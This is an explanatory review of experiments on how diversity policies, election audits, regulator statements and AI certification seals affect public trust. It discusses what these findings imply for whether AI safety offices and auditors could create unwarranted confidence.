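Brady, Kaiser and colleagues repeated the shortlist experiment with 113 women in *It's Fair for Us* (2014), because women have more reason than men to look closely at how a company treats women. The women's course raised their rating of the firm from 4.85 to 5.60, a slightly larger increase than among men, and made them less supportive of a lawsuit. Like the men, they remembered only about 15 female applicants.

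Brady and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 141 female students and 238 other women, in which participants read about a lawsuit but saw no proof of discrimination. A training course or an award again made the company seem fairer. In the last experiment, the award had this effect mainly on women who held what psychologists call benevolent sexist beliefs, for example that men should protect and provide for women. It had no effect on women who rejected these beliefs.

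Dover, Major and Kaiser found a similar split among Latino participants, according to Brady and colleagues. A company with an award for Latino diversity seemed fairer than one with an award for service, but only to people who believed strongly that anyone who works hard can get ahead in America. The sample was small, and participants learned nothing about how the company actually treated Latinos. Some participants were evidently swayed by the award despite being Latino themselves, while general scepticism about the system may have protected others.

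Members of minorities may also look for evidence behind a company's statements. *Show Don't Tell* (2020) found, across four studies with 871 participants in total, that evidence of diversity shaped minorities' expectations of an employer, but an expressed commitment to diversity did not.

Kirby, Kaiser and Major, in *Insidious Procedures*, asked 851 students to judge a hiring rule rather than hiring results, because results are easier to explain away. The students read that a company was considering either standardised interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, or unstandardised ones, in which the interviewer chooses the questions. Earlier research had found that unstandardised interviews lead to more racial bias. The company had won an award either for diversity or for customer care.

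At the company with the customer care award, students rated the biased, unstandardised interview 2.63 out of 5 for fairness to minorities and the standardised one 3.44. At the company with the diversity award, the ratings were 2.92 and 3.42. The diversity award narrowed the gap from 0.81 points to 0.50, but students still rated the standardised interview as fairer. The result was the same whether or not they had learned that 92% of the company's employees were White. White students were also more willing to support the unstandardised interview when the company had the diversity award, but minority students were not.

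Students may have assumed that interviewers at a company with a diversity award would use their freedom well. Kirby and colleagues think this unlikely, because students considered unstandardised interviews less fair to minorities than to White applicants even when the company had the award. But the award could have reduced students' worry about misuse without removing it. People might give a company the same benefit of the doubt when its safety committee's charter is vague about the committee's powers.

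### Larger samples and smaller effects

The table lists the experiments that measured perceived fairness, in order of size. It gives the effect of the policy, course or award in standard deviations, which allows comparison between different scales.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues, pay records | 39 | 0.66 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, Novartis lawsuit | 55 | 0.64 |
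| Kaiser and colleagues, shortlist | 66 | 0.72 |
| Brady and colleagues, shortlist | 113 | 0.68 |
| Brady and colleagues, student sample | 141 | 0.62 |
| Brady and colleagues, Novartis lawsuit | 238 | 0.31 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, promotion figures | 243 | 0.21 |
| Kirby and colleagues, unstandardised interview | about half of 851 | 0.26 |

The five smallest experiments found effects of 0.62 or more, and the three largest found effects of about half that size or less. This pattern often arises because small studies reach significance, and so get published, mainly when chance has exaggerated their results. The materials may explain some of the difference, since a few changed words in a company statement are probably less memorable than a whole training course. But the smaller Novartis experiment also relied on a single sentence, and its effect was twice that of the larger one. Several of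 Kaiser and colleagues' other results, including those on support for a lawsuit or a complainant, were also close to the threshold of significance.

Later studies with larger samples suggest that the effect is real but small. *Supplementary Outcomes and Analyses*, which accompanies a later paper on diversity initiatives and hiring, covers three studies with about 3,600 people in total. In all three, participants thought a company that promoted diversity was less likely to discriminate against minorities. The differences were between 0.18 and 0.33 points on a seven-point scale and explained at most 1.6% of the variation in answers. In two of the studies, participants also thought this company was more likely to discriminate against White employees, so a symbolic structure can make people less suspicious of one bias but more suspicious of another. The studies tested the same idea as Kaiser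 and colleagues' experiments but used different materials, so they are not exact replications.

Attempts to replicate related findings have had mixed results. FORRT's *Social identity contingencies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to reproduce a 2008 finding that signs of fairness increased trust in companies with few minority employees among Black participants but not White ones. Clearer Thinking's *Report #2* describes a more successful replication, in which 13 of 17 findings held up. It repeated a study from a 2022 paper by Kroeper, Williams and Murphy, which concluded that companies seem less sincere when they misrepresent their gender diversity.

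### Judges who accepted a policy as evidence

People paid 25 cents for an online study have little reason to investigate whether a company's policy works, but judges have much more, and they hear evidence from both sides. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how judges treated such policies in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. The study counted a judge as deferring to a policy if the judge treated it as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the policy was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not.

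In one case described in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), an appeals court held it against a dismissed employee that he had not used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In another, a woman accused her supervisor of harassment. The employer's policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

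Deference became more common over time. It occurred in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found none before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it occurred in almost 30% of opinions.

Edelman's explanation begins with the vagueness of the civil rights statutes, which prohibited discrimination but did not require any particular office or policy to prevent it. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written rules and complaint procedures to signal that they took the law seriously, and these measures spread until people expected them of any well-run organisation. Many employers kept them separate from everyday practice, which sociologists call decoupling. An employer might appoint an equal-opportunity manager but give that person no authority to change anyone's behaviour. Employers' lawyers then presented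 the measures in court as evidence of compliance. Most federal judges had held leadership roles in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, and they increasingly accepted the argument. Companies had helped to define what it meant to obey a law that was supposed to constrain them, which Edelman called legal endogeneity. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on her later book, adds that the process preserves managers' freedom to run the company as they wish.

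Some of these measures do work. Krieger and colleagues note that the number of women and minorities in management rose when employers were accountable for meeting concrete goals, such as hiring targets with deadlines in agreements with a federal agency. Diversity training and networking programmes, which lack this accountability, had little effect.

Krieger and colleagues also compared deference with case outcomes. The odds that an employee won at least partially were about two-thirds lower for each policy that a judge deferred to without examining it. The reduction was only slightly larger for each policy that a judge had examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many policies as they examined and approved.

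This does not prove that deference decided the cases, because judges who had already made up their minds might have mentioned the employer's policies to justify their rulings. Krieger and colleagues admit that written opinions cannot settle the matter, but they give reasons to doubt that this explains the whole association. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it remained when the researchers compared different opinions by the same judge. They did not measure whether the rulings were correct, and some employers whose policies escaped scrutiny may have deserved to win.

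### What would have to be true of AI safety offices

The diversity experiments varied whether a company had a policy, course or award, but none compared a diversity officer who could overrule managers with one who could not. They therefore measure how much a symbolic structure improves a company's image, but not whether people would have trusted the company more if the structure had real power. None involved an AI company, so applying the results to AI safety offices requires several assumptions.

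One assumption in applying these findings to AI companies is that people see a safety office as a normal sign of a responsible company. Diversity policies were widespread long before Kaiser and colleagues ran their experiments, and judges deferred to them more as they became common. Safety offices at AI companies are much newer. If they follow the same course, they may reassure people more as they spread, whether or not they become more effective.

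People would also have to lack clear evidence of how well the office works. A simple comparison of promotion rates had a far larger effect than a diversity statement, and the statement's effect was clearest among people who saw no figures. Most outsiders are in that position with AI safety, because they cannot look up how many warnings a safety office gave or how many were ignored by managers. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the law required a ruling on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intentions. An overseer's independence is similarly hard to observe.

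The analogy also assumes that people judge safety much as they judge fairness. A diversity policy suggests that a company has good intentions, and good intentions help a great deal in treating people fairly. They help less in finding a dangerous flaw in an AI system, which also takes technical skill. A reader who understands this may be less impressed by an office whose staff merely seem sincere.

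Diversity awards did little to make companies look fair to women who rejected benevolent sexism or to Latinos who doubted that American society rewards hard work. If distrust of AI companies works the same way, a safety office would mainly reassure people already inclined to trust the company that set it up.

The findings about complaints are the most relevant to employees. Participants found complainants less believable when the employer had a diversity policy or award. Similarly, colleagues might be more likely to disbelieve an engineer who warns that an AI company is ignoring a danger if the company has a safety office, because they would expect the office to have dealt with any real problem. Colleagues who had seen the office overruled would presumably be less reassured by it. But the managers in Kaiser and colleagues' last experiment knew their employers first-hand, and reflecting on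 their employers' diversity programmes still made them more sceptical of a complaint. Nobody checked whether those programmes worked, so some of the managers may have been right to trust them.

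## Election audits and public regulators: what moves confidence in a checker

Election auditors and public regulators are closer to AI overseers than a company's diversity office is, because their main job is to check other people's work. After many American elections, officials or contractors recount a sample of the ballots, often 1% to 5%, and compare the result with the original count. Most audits find a few errors and confirm the winner, so voters learn that the count was imperfect but gave the right result.

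In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) tested which features of an audit raise confidence in an election. The survey firm YouGov ran their experiments with 2,000 Americans after the November 2022 elections. They concluded that how an audit is done affects confidence much more than what it finds, unless it finds very large errors. A revised version, forthcoming in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, reaches the same main conclusion.

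### How many errors people tolerate

In one experiment, every participant read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that audits had taken place and that none had changed the outcome. The remaining participants read all of this and that one state's audit had found a difference of either 0.02% or 1% in the total vote count. Everyone then rated their confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won, that the election was accurate and secure, and that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

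News of an audit alone barely changed confidence in the winner (by 0.005). Jaffe and colleagues do not state the scale, but the figures fit one from 0 to 1. Compared with the control group, confidence was 0.060 higher among participants who read about a 0.02% discrepancy and 0.055 higher among those who read about a 1% discrepancy. Neither discrepancy had a significant effect on the other two ratings, and the effect of the 1% discrepancy lost significance when the researchers included people who had failed attention checks. These results are weak evidence that audits reassure people, but confidence was not noticeably lower when the reported discrepancy was fifty times larger.

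One explanation is that participants expected worse. Only about a third of them thought officials normally miscount fewer than 1% of ballots, so for most people a 1% error in a single state may have been good news. If so, Republicans should have gained the most confidence, because most of them thought the normal figure was above 5%. The 0.02% discrepancy did raise Republicans' confidence more than Democrats' (by about 0.10, compared with 0.03), but the 1% discrepancy had little effect on either party. These estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out the explanation.

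Jaffe and colleagues chose both figures to be unsurprising, but 1% now looks high. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* that audits changed the net presidential count by about 0.007%, although the discrepancy in a single state can be larger.

A separate question tested much larger errors. Participants imagined that Candidate A had beaten Candidate B by 1,000 votes and that an audit had then found a difference of 10, 100 or 500 votes. Confidence was 0.049 lower with a difference of 100 votes than with 10, and 0.147 lower with 500. The drop at 500 makes sense, because if 500 of B's votes had been credited to A, correcting the mistake would produce a tie. But confidence also fell at 100, when A would still have won comfortably. People evidently respond to an audit's findings when they can compare the errors with the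 margin of victory.

### Choosing between two counties

The main evidence that conduct matters more than findings comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options and researchers randomly set several features of each. The researchers infer which features matter to people from their choices, so nobody has to say. *Countering Authoritarian Behavior in Democracies*, a study of voters, points out that this reduces the pressure to give socially acceptable answers.

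Jaffe and colleagues showed each participant three pairs of counties and asked which county's election results inspired more confidence. The descriptions varied the share of ballots in the audit, the number of ballots by which the count had changed, who did the audit, whether the public could see the results, which party won, and whether the race was for president or school board. The effect of a feature is the average change in the probability that participants choose a county when that feature changes and the others stay the same. For publication, the calculation is:

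Effect of publication = average of [P(chosen | results posted, other features) − P(chosen | results withheld, same other features)]

The table gives the effects in percentage points, weighted by how common each feature is in practice.

| Change in the county's audit or election | All participants | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results posted publicly instead of withheld | 21.9 | 22.6 | 24.1 |
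| Results given to the media instead of withheld | 17.7 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| 10% of ballots audited instead of 1% | 15.0 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
| 5% of ballots audited instead of 1% | 8.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Outside contractor instead of local officials | 3.4 | 11.9 | −4.9 |
| Discrepancy of 100 ballots instead of none | 0.9 | 7.4 | −3.8 |
| Republican winner instead of Democrat | −1.6 | 15.1 | −13.6 |

Publication and the size of the audit mattered most. The number of errors had no significant effect overall or among Democrats. Republicans had significantly more confidence in a county whose audit found 100 errors than in one whose audit found none, perhaps because they suspected that an audit that found no errors had not been thorough. This could be a chance finding, though, because so many comparisons were made.

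Who did the audit mattered little overall, but only because Democrats' and Republicans' reactions offset each other. Jaffe and colleagues trace the split to two reviews of the 2020 election. In Arizona, the Republican-controlled legislature hired a company called Cyber Ninjas, and in Wisconsin, the Republican speaker of the state assembly hired a former judge, Michael Gableman. Both reviewers came from outside the election offices, but many Democrats regarded them as partisan. People therefore don't necessarily consider an outside auditor independent, and their judgment may also depend on who hired it.

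In the study by Jaffe and colleagues, publication had a larger effect than a win for the participant's own party. This seems to contradict the Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, in which a favourable outcome nearly always mattered more than the procedure. But MacCoun's warning against comparing the strength of factors applies here. The study compared full publication with secrecy, an extreme contrast, while the discrepancies ranged only from 0 to 100 ballots. The counties were also fictional, so participants had little reason to care who won.

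Real elections give people more reason to care. In the 2022 survey, most Democrats but only 13% of Republicans thought officials miscount fewer than 1% of ballots. After Donald Trump won in 2024, about six in ten people in each party thought the national count had been accurate, according to AP-NORC's *Most are confident votes were counted accurately in the 2024 presidential election* (2025). The surveys asked different questions, but the fact that the gap closed suggests that who wins strongly affects trust in the count. Other factors must matter too, because the Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections' *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections* found that confidence fell over the following year among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

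### Whether people are wrong to judge an audit by its conduct

It can be reasonable to care more about how an election audit was done than about what it found. An audit exists mainly to confirm the winner, and a few errors that leave the winner unchanged are no reason to doubt the result. In the terms that Jacovi and colleagues use for trust, the contract is to name the right winner, which doesn't require counting every ballot perfectly.

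Much of what participants preferred also makes an audit more reliable. Suppose machines misread 100 of a county's 100,000 ballots. If an auditor examines a random share *s* of the ballots, the chance of missing every error is roughly (1 − *s*)^100, which is about 37% for a 1% audit, 0.6% for a 5% audit, and less than one in 30,000 for a 10% audit. Someone who prefers the larger audit is responding to its ability to detect errors, even though its size is also a visible part of the procedure.

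Publication can be good evidence too, if it lets other people repeat the work. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, describe a Florida project that puts images of ballots online with the audit results, so anyone who doubts the auditor can look at the ballots. A dishonest auditor would find it much harder to publish thousands of images that agree with a false total than to post the total alone. But participants in the conjoint experiment learned only that a county had posted its results, not whether anyone could check them.

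People have reason to care who does an audit, because the auditor's employer and political ties are among the few signs of independence that outsiders can see. But Republicans and Democrats interpreted the same sign in opposite ways, and they cannot both have been right about a particular contractor.

These results don't show that participants' trust was warranted. Participants took each description as fact, and no county falsely claimed to have audited 10% of its ballots. The experiment shows which features people like, but not whether they would notice an auditor who faked them. Voters have little help spotting such fakes outside experiments. A review by the MIT Election Data and Science Lab (2023) called research on audits thin and audit standards immature, and found that little of the work had been documented.

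*Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, a report on an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans in autumn 2024, gives stronger evidence that telling people about an audit raises their confidence. Participants saw a graphic about a real audit's process, its results or both, while a control group saw one about recycling. All three versions raised confidence in elections in the audited jurisdiction but did not seem to raise confidence in elections elsewhere.

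### What regulators gain by explaining themselves

In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues tested whether regulators gain trust by publishing their decisions. Each of the 1,546 Dutch participants read about one of three real agencies, which supervise financial markets, health care and education. A control group read only a general description of the agency. Everyone else also read that the agency had caught an institution breaking the rules, given the institution a year to improve and then penalized it. Some of them read nothing more, while others also read about the steps that led to the penalty (such as hearings), the reasons for it, or both.

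Participants who read about the decision trusted the agency more, but the difference was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in trust, and was not significant for the financial regulator. Across the three agencies, describing the process or the reasons raised trust no more than stating the decision alone. Giving reasons had an additional effect only for the education inspectorate, whose penalty participants considered the most difficult decision.

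The gain may have come from learning about the penalty rather than from openness. Everyone outside the control group learned that the agency had punished a rule-breaker, and participants generally approved more of the penalty than of the second chance. To isolate the effect of openness, the researchers would have had to tell the control group about the penalty in some other way, such as through a news report. But a general liking for tough regulators may not explain the gain either. *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, an experiment with 5,765 people in six countries, found no overall effect of enforcement style on trust, although strictness was a partial exception.

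The Dutch survey also shows that people can trust a regulator they know little about. Before the experiment, 62.8% of participants said they trusted the financial regulator to do its job well, but only 27.8% said they had a reasonably good idea of what it does. At least 35% therefore trusted it without that knowledge.

Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, studied what a regulator should say after it has failed. They gave 1,568 Danes realistic news stories about people poisoned by pesticides on broccoli, a data leak from an unsecured hospital server, and a bank whose faulty IT system overcharged its customers. The stories blamed lax regulation, except for a version of the bank story that blamed excessive regulation. In some versions, the regulator refused to comment. In others, it took one of four approaches:

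- It admitted the problem but said that it had operated within acceptable standards.
- It admitted the problem but blamed a lack of resources.
- It accepted responsibility and apologised.
- It accepted responsibility and said that it had assigned more staff.

A control group read the story without any mention of a comment. The table shows average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, after the stories about lax regulation. It combines the two replies that admitted a problem and the two that accepted responsibility.

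| Regulator | No mention of a comment | Refused to comment | Admitted the problem | Accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |

Accepting responsibility produced significantly more trust than refusing to comment in all three stories, by about half a point. Compared with making no mention of a comment, it significantly increased trust only for the data protection regulator. In most cases, then, responding avoided the harm of a refusal but did not clearly increase trust beyond that. When the bank story blamed excessive regulation, none of the replies made a significant difference to trust.

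The regulator's claim that it had operated within acceptable standards is the response most relevant to regulatory capture. It earned significantly more trust than a refusal to comment in the food and bank stories, even though it offered no remedy and people had already been harmed. A captured overseer that follows every rule could truthfully give the same answer. Participants could not check whether the regulator had met the standards or whether the standards were good. The promise of more staff also earned more trust than a refusal to comment in two stories, and participants could not check that either.

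### Experts and the public

In *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues surveyed 752 decision-makers in six European countries, including politicians, officials, and representatives of regulated companies and interest groups. Because they work with regulators, these respondents should know more about them than most people do. Each read about a fictional energy regulator, either national or EU-level. An independent committee had criticised it for failing to recruit highly qualified staff, for irregularities in its purchasing, and for applying rules too strictly without considering differences between companies. The committee examined the regulator again a few years later. In some versions it found that the regulator had improved, and in others that it had not.

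On an eleven-point scale, participants' average trust was 6.32 if the regulator had improved and 5.18 if it had not, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Trust varied little by level of government, averaging 5.84 for the national regulator and 5.68 for the EU one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Kappler and colleagues acknowledge that they described performance in detail but mentioned the level of government only at the start, which may have weakened its effect. They also did not vary the regulator's independence, so the experiment cannot show whether experts care more about performance than about independence.

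The result of this experiment depended heavily on the committee. Participants did not have to judge the regulator's performance from its own statements, because the committee had measured it twice and the researchers told them that the committee was independent. Most people observing a real regulator have no such outside check, and even with one, they would have to decide whether to trust the committee as well.

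The description of good performance could also fit a captured regulator. One of the faults was excessive strictness towards companies, so a regulator could improve partly by becoming more accommodating, which may be sensible or may be a result of capture. Representatives of companies and their associations trusted the regulator less overall than other participants did (5.43 against 5.94), but news of the improvement raised trust about equally in both groups.

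Kappler and colleagues suggest that experts and ordinary citizens base their trust on at least partly different things. But they did not survey ordinary citizens, and the experiments with the public used different materials. Citizens might respond as strongly as experts to a clear verdict from an independent committee. American voters lost confidence when they could see that an audit's errors were large compared with the winning margin. Some of the apparent difference between experts and the public may therefore come from what researchers told them rather than how they reason.

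Insiders can also trust a system because they have a stake in it. *Confidence in elections among U.S. local officials* reports that 83% of local elected officials were very confident in the accuracy of their own community's vote count, compared with about 60% of registered voters. For the national count, the figures were 54% and 37%. The officials probably knew more about how votes are counted, but they also held their jobs because they had won elections.

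Employees of AI companies are in a similar position, and few can consult an independent assessment of the overseer. Voters can judge whether a counting error matters by comparing it with the winning margin. The public has no such standard for AI audits, because nobody can say how many faults an auditor could miss before its approval became worthless. People may therefore find an AI auditor's findings even harder to interpret than a number of miscounted ballots.

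## What the public trusts in AI seals, audits and regulators

An auditor tests an AI system against a list of criteria, and if the system passes, the company may display a certification seal. The seal usually carries no figures, unlike the report of an election audit. Most people who see the seal will never read the audit, so their trust depends on what they think of the seal and its issuer.

### Labels that raise trust

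Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of labels on AI systems in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They used the Digital Trust Label, a real seal that a Swiss non-profit foundation had developed for digital services. To get the label, a company requests an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts double-checks the auditors' report, and the company must fix any faults before it receives the label. The label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time.

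The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Participants considered three high-stakes uses of AI (medical diagnosis, loan approval and hiring) and three low-stakes ones (music, route planning and price comparison). The label significantly raised trust in the AI and willingness to use it in both kinds of use, and more so when the stakes were high. But the same people rated several versions, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected the label to help. In the interviews, people strongly preferred independent audits. They thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but it did less for worries about how well the AI worked.

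Three later experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) also found that labels raise trust. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system would decide whom to interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI and an explanation of what it meant. Everyone then rated the system's competence and good intentions, and their own intention to use such systems, on seven-point scales. The second experiment added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The third used only the detailed label and added systems that judged university applications or recommended music and television series.

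The table shows how many points higher the ratings were with a label than without one.

| Experiment and label | People in the experiment | Competence | Good intentions | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Second, detailed label | 232 | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Third, detailed label | 846 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

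The effects in the second experiment look too large. The simple label raised ratings of competence more than twice as much as in the first experiment, although the AI system was the same. The 95% confidence intervals (0.52 to 1.38 in the first experiment and 1.75 to 2.36 in the second) do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and nothing obvious in the design explains it either. The researchers recruited both samples through social media and direct messages, so some participants may have known them and wanted to help.

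The third experiment is more informative, because its participants came from a commercial panel and roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Labelled systems were still rated substantially more competent, by about 0.65 standard deviations. However, everyone who saw an unlabelled system also read that it "has not received a certification label". The gap may therefore combine a gain from the seal with a loss from that statement, which few real products would carry.

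Participants also had good reason to believe this label, because they read that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system against the European Commission group's criteria. They were not told who funded the foundation. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a certifier that sounds expert and disinterested when they know nothing else about it or the AI system.

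The label improved people's view of the system's intentions as well as its competence. In the third experiment, ratings of good intentions rose by 0.94 points. One of the statements behind that score was "MyJob cares about my well-being", which no panel of experts could certify about a program that sorts job applications. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, people seem to have extended their trust well beyond the contract that the audit covered.

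Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on the stakes. It was about as large for a system that recommends songs as for one that rejects job applicants. They suggest that people treat a label as a symbol of credibility and assume the certifier has already accounted for the higher risk. If so, a label would reassure people just as much where a careless audit could do the most harm. This explanation remains a guess, because the researchers did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

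### Products without a label

A seal can also make products without one look worse. In the third experiment, people who had seen a certified system rated an uncertified one 0.30 points lower for competence, and were 0.29 points less willing to use it, than people who had seen no certified system. An honest company that refused to buy a worthless seal could therefore lose trust to a competitor that bought one.

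People do not generally treat an unlabelled product as suspect. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label showing low, medium or high trustworthiness. People trusted products with higher ratings more, wanted to use them more and thought they were worth more. They rated products with no label about the same as products with a medium one. An earlier study of data-security labels had found the same pattern.

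Pfeuffer cites research in which people wrongly assumed that safeguards for AI products were already in place, which may be why they gave unlabelled products the benefit of the doubt. If labels are voluntary, a company whose product would earn a low rating can leave the label off and receive a medium level of trust. Labels would then inform people mainly about products with better ratings.

The results also show that people read what a label says and are not simply reassured by an official-looking mark, because participants trusted a product less when its label showed a low level. A pass-or-fail seal doesn't show people bad results in the same way, because a product that fails has no seal to display.

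### Why some seals have no effect

Seals do not raise trust in every experiment. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data. According to its abstract, seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

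That exception could explain much of the conflict. If *s* is the share of people who trust the issuer, *g* the change in their trust when they see its seal, and *h* the change among everyone else, then:

Average effect of a seal = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

Suppose 40% of people trust the issuer and gain half a point, while the others become slightly suspicious and lose 0.2 points. The average effect is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08 points, which most experiments would be too small to detect. If 90% trust the same issuer, the average effect is 0.43 points. De Almeida and colleagues described an issuer that few people would have reason to distrust, so this explanation predicts a large average effect.

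Trust in the issuer is only a plausible explanation, because the experiments also differed in other ways. People who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI, so trust in the issuer may not be what made the seal work. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment services, reviews other possible explanations. A 2008 study found that labels had no effect and suggested that participants had not understood them or were unfamiliar with them. A 2020 study proposed a tipping point above which a label no longer raises trust in a system.

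Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted verification of an AI system most, but understood verification seals least. People may ask for the most rigorous check and then be unable to recognise it. What they say they value may also differ from what changes their minds. In a 2020 survey cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, about 71% of investors who had used such services said credentials were very important when they looked for a financial adviser. This figure does not show how many of them could tell a demanding credential from an easy one.

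*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also notes the conflicting results and concludes that the effects of labels on trust are "not universal". It draws on a theory of persuasion in which people use a label either as a shortcut or as a prompt to think harder. This difference could matter a good deal when a certifier has been captured, because people who use its seal as a shortcut will probably not ask who issued it. Those who think harder might ask, but they would still need information to find the answer.

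Scharowski and colleagues describe a third-party certifier as a "trust surrogate", since people who cannot judge an AI system can trust the certifier instead. But these people are unlikely to be able to judge the certifier either, and may trust it for its familiar name or official tone.

### When a certified system performs badly

People can sometimes check a seal against their own experience. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of a 2026 research paper with the same title, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied the system's reliability and whether it had a certificate.

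Before using the system, people trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87) if it had a certificate. After using it, they judged it mainly by its reliability, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. But the certificate had also raised expectations, so people were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

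The claim that certified systems lose more trust when they fail comes from this study. Its summary describes an indirect effect, in which a certificate makes people more disappointed when the system fails, and that disappointment lowers their trust. This does not establish that people ended up trusting a bad certified system less than a bad uncertified one, because the certified system started with more trust. The certificate also had a benefit, since people who used an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified.

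An earlier experiment also suggests that visible faults can outweigh reassuring information. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) found that signs of careful data labelling made people trust an AI system more, but not when the system showed bias.

Both results are encouraging for everyday products, because users find out fairly quickly whether the product works, but less so for the dangers that most concern AI overseers. An auditor may certify that an AI system will not escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, and almost no user will ever see whether that is true. People would keep the higher trust and lower vigilance that the certificate gave them, without the experience that corrected both in the experiment. The experiment, as summarised, also did not measure whether people blamed the certifier, so a certifier could keep its reputation while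 each company took the blame for its own product.

### Who does the checking

Several experiments tested whether people care who audits or certifies AI. In a survey of 3,002 people that used an information experiment and a conjoint design, respondents rewarded firms for having audits but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The researchers' short summary gives no effect sizes.

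*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments with 203 Germans. According to the abstract, the choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy the AI seemed. The criteria and frequency of certification had moderate effects, while a code of conduct or self-certification had almost none. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the development process or the company's AI management system. They preferred a certificate for the management system only for low-risk uses. So when the danger is greater, people may prefer evidence about the product to more procedure.

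Results from Britain are less reassuring. In Blösser and Weihrauch's *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, 404 people read about eight uses of AI, including social housing allocation, predictive policing, medical imaging and insurance pricing. Each participant rated from 1 to 7 how far they would approve of only one type of certifier. Everyone read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards.

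Average approval was 4.79 for a government institution, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial third party and 4.17 for a company's own declaration. The government's lead over the two commercial options was statistically significant, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but its lead over the non-governmental organisation was not. The preference for government appeared in health and safety but not in finance or social services. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain partly because trust in government was lower there than elsewhere in Europe, so the preference may be stronger in other countries.

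The last two scores are almost identical, although a company that certifies itself has no outside check. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that people did not understand the difference, or imagined that a self-certifying company has something like an ethics board. If so, participants overlooked a lack of independence. Some may instead have suspected a lack of independence that nobody had mentioned, reasoning that a firm that audits for profit is no more independent than the company it audits. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and with about 100 people in each group it could also have missed a real difference of up to half a point.

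Self-certification may have done so much worse in Germany because of how participants made their judgements. The conjoint format makes the difference between an outside auditor and the company itself easy to notice, whereas each British participant saw only one certifier. Blösser and Weihrauch found larger differences between certifiers in a pilot study where people rated all of them, although the pilot also used a less representative sample and named real firms as examples. Shoppers and newspaper readers usually see one seal at a time, so their reactions may be closer to those in the main British study.

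### Choosing a regulator

Certificates are mostly voluntary, whereas a regulator can compel a company to comply. Leidorf-Tidå and König argue in *Designing for trust* that most citizens lack the expertise and information to evaluate AI and must depend on regulators to do it. People's trust in AI might then depend more on how they see the regulator than on the AI itself. If that is right, a captured regulator with a good reputation could create unwarranted trust in every system it supervises. Leidorf-Tidå and König use a conjoint experiment to study which kind of regulation people expect to work best, but the conference abstract reports no results.

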